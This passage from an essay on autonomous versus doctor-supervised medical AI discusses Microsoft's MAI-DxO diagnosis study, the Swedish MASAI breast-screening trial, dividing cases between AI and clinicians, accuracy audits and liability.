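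In Gor's study, however, teams of quiz players and AIs were right far more often than either alone, even though the players were right less often than the AIs. People can sometimes recognise a good answer they could not have produced, especially when they can compare answers from two AIs.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

Most tests of medical AI start with a summary that already contains the important facts. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). In a study published in Science in October 2026, Microsoft's researchers instead made both the AI and the doctors ask for those facts.

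*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explained the method. The researchers took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and hid all but a short introduction. The doctor or AI could ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acted as gatekeeper and revealed a finding only when asked for it. If a test was not in the file, the gatekeeper invented a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. A second model judged whether the final diagnosis was close enough to the right one for treatment to be largely the same.

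Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the others' work for consistency.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores from the Science paper, which also covered more typical emergency cases.

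| | Very hard cases | Typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | 47% |

EconoTimes specifies the references only for the hard cases. Without references, the physicians got 22 percent of the hard cases right. References raised that by 14 points, which suggests that their scores depended a good deal on what help they could get. They were generalists working alone, whereas a doctor in practice would call a specialist about a baffling patient. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 points.

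The hard cases also can't show how often the AI would alarm people who have nothing serious, because the journal chooses cases that are puzzling. A system that looks for unusual diseases will do well on them, but could order many needless tests in a clinic where most headaches have no serious cause.

An earlier study, also in Science, used the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a case in which an OpenAI model correctly flagged possible heart inflammation from lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body, based on a patient's records. At triage, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67 percent of the 76 patients, compared with 55 percent for a physician. The advantage was 12 points rather than 33 or 47, but the model was also older.

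Neither comparison tests a doctor supervising the AI, which is the arrangement Emanuel and colleagues criticise. A doctor who would have scored 36 percent alone might still catch some of MAI-DxO's mistakes, or might override some of its correct answers.

### When the expert can catch the system's errors

Whether an expert can help by supervising the system depends partly on whether the two make the same mistakes. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu divide tasks into four zones, according to whether the expert or the system is more accurate and whether their errors differ. The table shows what each zone implies for how to use the system.

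| | Mostly the same errors | Different errors |
|---|---|---|
| System more accurate | The expert can correct very little, so the system could decide alone | The expert can correct a lot, but only by choosing the right cases to override |
| Expert more accurate | The advice adds little | The system is a useful second opinion |

In the earlier example of 100 patients, the expert was right about 10 of the 15 patients the system got wrong, so perfect overrides would have raised the score from 85 to 95. If the expert had been right about only one of those 15, perfect overrides would have raised it only to 86. The expert could be as accurate overall as the system in both cases, so comparing a doctor's score with an AI's is not enough to show that the doctor is unnecessary.

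Doctors' errors seem to differ from those of language models. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that when AI failed, people often knew the correct diagnosis, and that groups containing several people and several AIs were the most reliable. Everyone answered separately, and the researchers then combined the answers with a formula, so nobody had to decide whether to override anyone. That may be why the groups avoided the losses Vaccaro and colleagues found. ICT&health's *Collaboration between humans and AI improves the diagnostic process* notes that the study used written case descriptions and covered only diagnosis.

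A task can also move from one zone to another. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but for years afterwards a person working with a computer could still play better than the computer alone. By 2017, according to Emanuel and colleagues, AI alone had surpassed the best human-AI teams. The same may happen in medicine, but chess is an easy case for autonomy because the computer has complete information about the position.

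### Dividing the cases

A hospital can use different arrangements for different patients. A system that is more accurate than the expert overall can still be less accurate on a recognisable group of cases, and the hospital can send those cases to the expert. Suppose the system is confident about 50 of the 100 patients and unsure about the rest.

| | System right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 confident cases | 48 | 36 |
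| 50 unsure cases | 37 | 39 |
| Total | 85 | 75 |

If the system decides the first 50 cases and the expert decides the rest, they get 87 right. That is only two more than the system gets alone, but the expert sees half as many patients and never has to judge whether to override the system. Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray calculations supported a similar division.

The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed this kind of role separation for radiology. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes Rajpurkar comparing current practice to "sprinkling digital fairy dust on broken workflows". In one of their models, the AI first prepares the clinical background from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and recommends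 follow-up. A third sends some cases to the AI alone, some to a radiologist alone and some to both. The first two divide the work within each case, so neither has to second-guess the other's interpretation. But a radiologist who reads a faulty summary first may still be misled before looking at the scan.

The largest test of a related idea is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 105,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is normal practice in much of Europe. In the other group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk images the program also marked suspicious areas.

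The investigators published the final results in January 2026. The results included interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |

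Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower, which could be chance (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher). The trial met its goal of showing that this rate would not be meaningfully worse.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, so finding them sooner helped the women if earlier treatment works better. Some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up can't show how many cancers belong to each group.

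MASAI is strong evidence for letting AI decide how to divide experts' attention, but weaker evidence for letting it decide without them, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from the scores used to assign readers and how much from the marks on the images. To test whether AI could clear the lowest-scoring mammograms alone, researchers would need a group of women whose mammograms no radiologist read.

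### Somebody has to look at the patient

In Microsoft's simulation, the gatekeeper would have disclosed the patient's dialysis catheter to anyone who asked, but Adam Hart saw one without asking. The published cases also contain only what some doctor noticed, tested for and wrote down, and the emergency records in the other Science study came from staff who had already seen the patients. An AI that does well with these records shows that it can reason about findings, but it still depends on people to collect many of them.

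The person who collects the findings need not make the decision. A nurse could examine the patient and report to an AI. But the nurse would have to know what was worth reporting, and would need a way to stop the treatment if the AI ignored the report. Hart had trouble getting a colleague to listen, and if the order for fluids had been fully automatic, there would have been no colleague to persuade.

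Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study should show how well the system gets information from real people, who forget details and volunteer others that nobody asked for.

Even then, a better diagnosis may not lead to a better outcome. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* urges caution about the JAMA essay because of medicine's decades of experience with improving the quality of care. The right diagnosis may not help a patient who can't afford the recommended drug or never returns for the scan.

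### Decisions without a single right answer

A case file can be enough to diagnose lupus, but whether an 85-year-old should have surgery depends on what the patient wants when the operation might add a year of life or end it next week. An AI can ask patients what they want, and some may tell it things they wouldn't tell a doctor. But the accuracy scores in the JAMA essay don't measure whether the AI gives those wishes the right weight.

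Emanuel and colleagues' fourth task, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, has a similar problem. Guidelines are usually a good standard, but they are written for typical patients, and Hart's patient was not typical.

Specialists often argue about such decisions in meetings called tumour boards, where surgeons, oncologists and radiologists discuss one patient's cancer. *Beyond autonomy*, an article arguing against autonomous medical AI, describes a Microsoft system that cut the preparation for these meetings from hours to minutes. The clinicians who used it said it could not replace the discussion. They may be biased, but the discussion does let people with different priorities object.

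For bail, legislators could choose in advance how much risk justifies jail and let the software apply that threshold. This would make the value judgement public, but nobody would hear why a defendant had missed court.

### Noticing when the system gets worse

Experts who review every recommendation may notice when a new scanner or a new group of patients makes the system less accurate. If the system decides alone, the hospital has to check for such drops in accuracy by having experts review a random sample of the system's decisions.

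A small sample can be enough to detect a large change. Suppose the system normally gets 2 percent of its cases wrong, and the hospital rechecks 100 cases a week and investigates if it finds six or more errors. The hospital would start a needless investigation in fewer than 2 percent of weeks. If the error rate rose to 8 percent, the hospital would have about an 80 percent chance of noticing in the first week. Smaller changes would take longer to detect, and a failure that affected only people with a rare condition might not appear in the sample at all.

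Such audits need experts who can still do the job without the system, so the deskilling that Emanuel and colleagues cite in favour of autonomy would also make autonomous systems harder to supervise. MASAI's arrangement has an advantage here because radiologists still read ordinary mammograms as well as difficult ones.

### Who answers for the harm

The medical reference service epocrates points out that health insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability assume a supervising human. Emanuel and colleagues predict autonomous AI in some, maybe many, clinical workflows by 2030, which leaves little time to change these arrangements.

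Autonomy could make responsibility clearer, though. Under the arrangement Ben Green criticises, a hospital can blame a doctor who had no realistic chance of catching the system's mistake. If no doctor is involved, the hospital and the developer have to divide responsibility between them, and an injured patient knows whom to sue. The law would still have to define negligence for a system that makes fewer mistakes than doctors but sometimes makes one that no doctor would.
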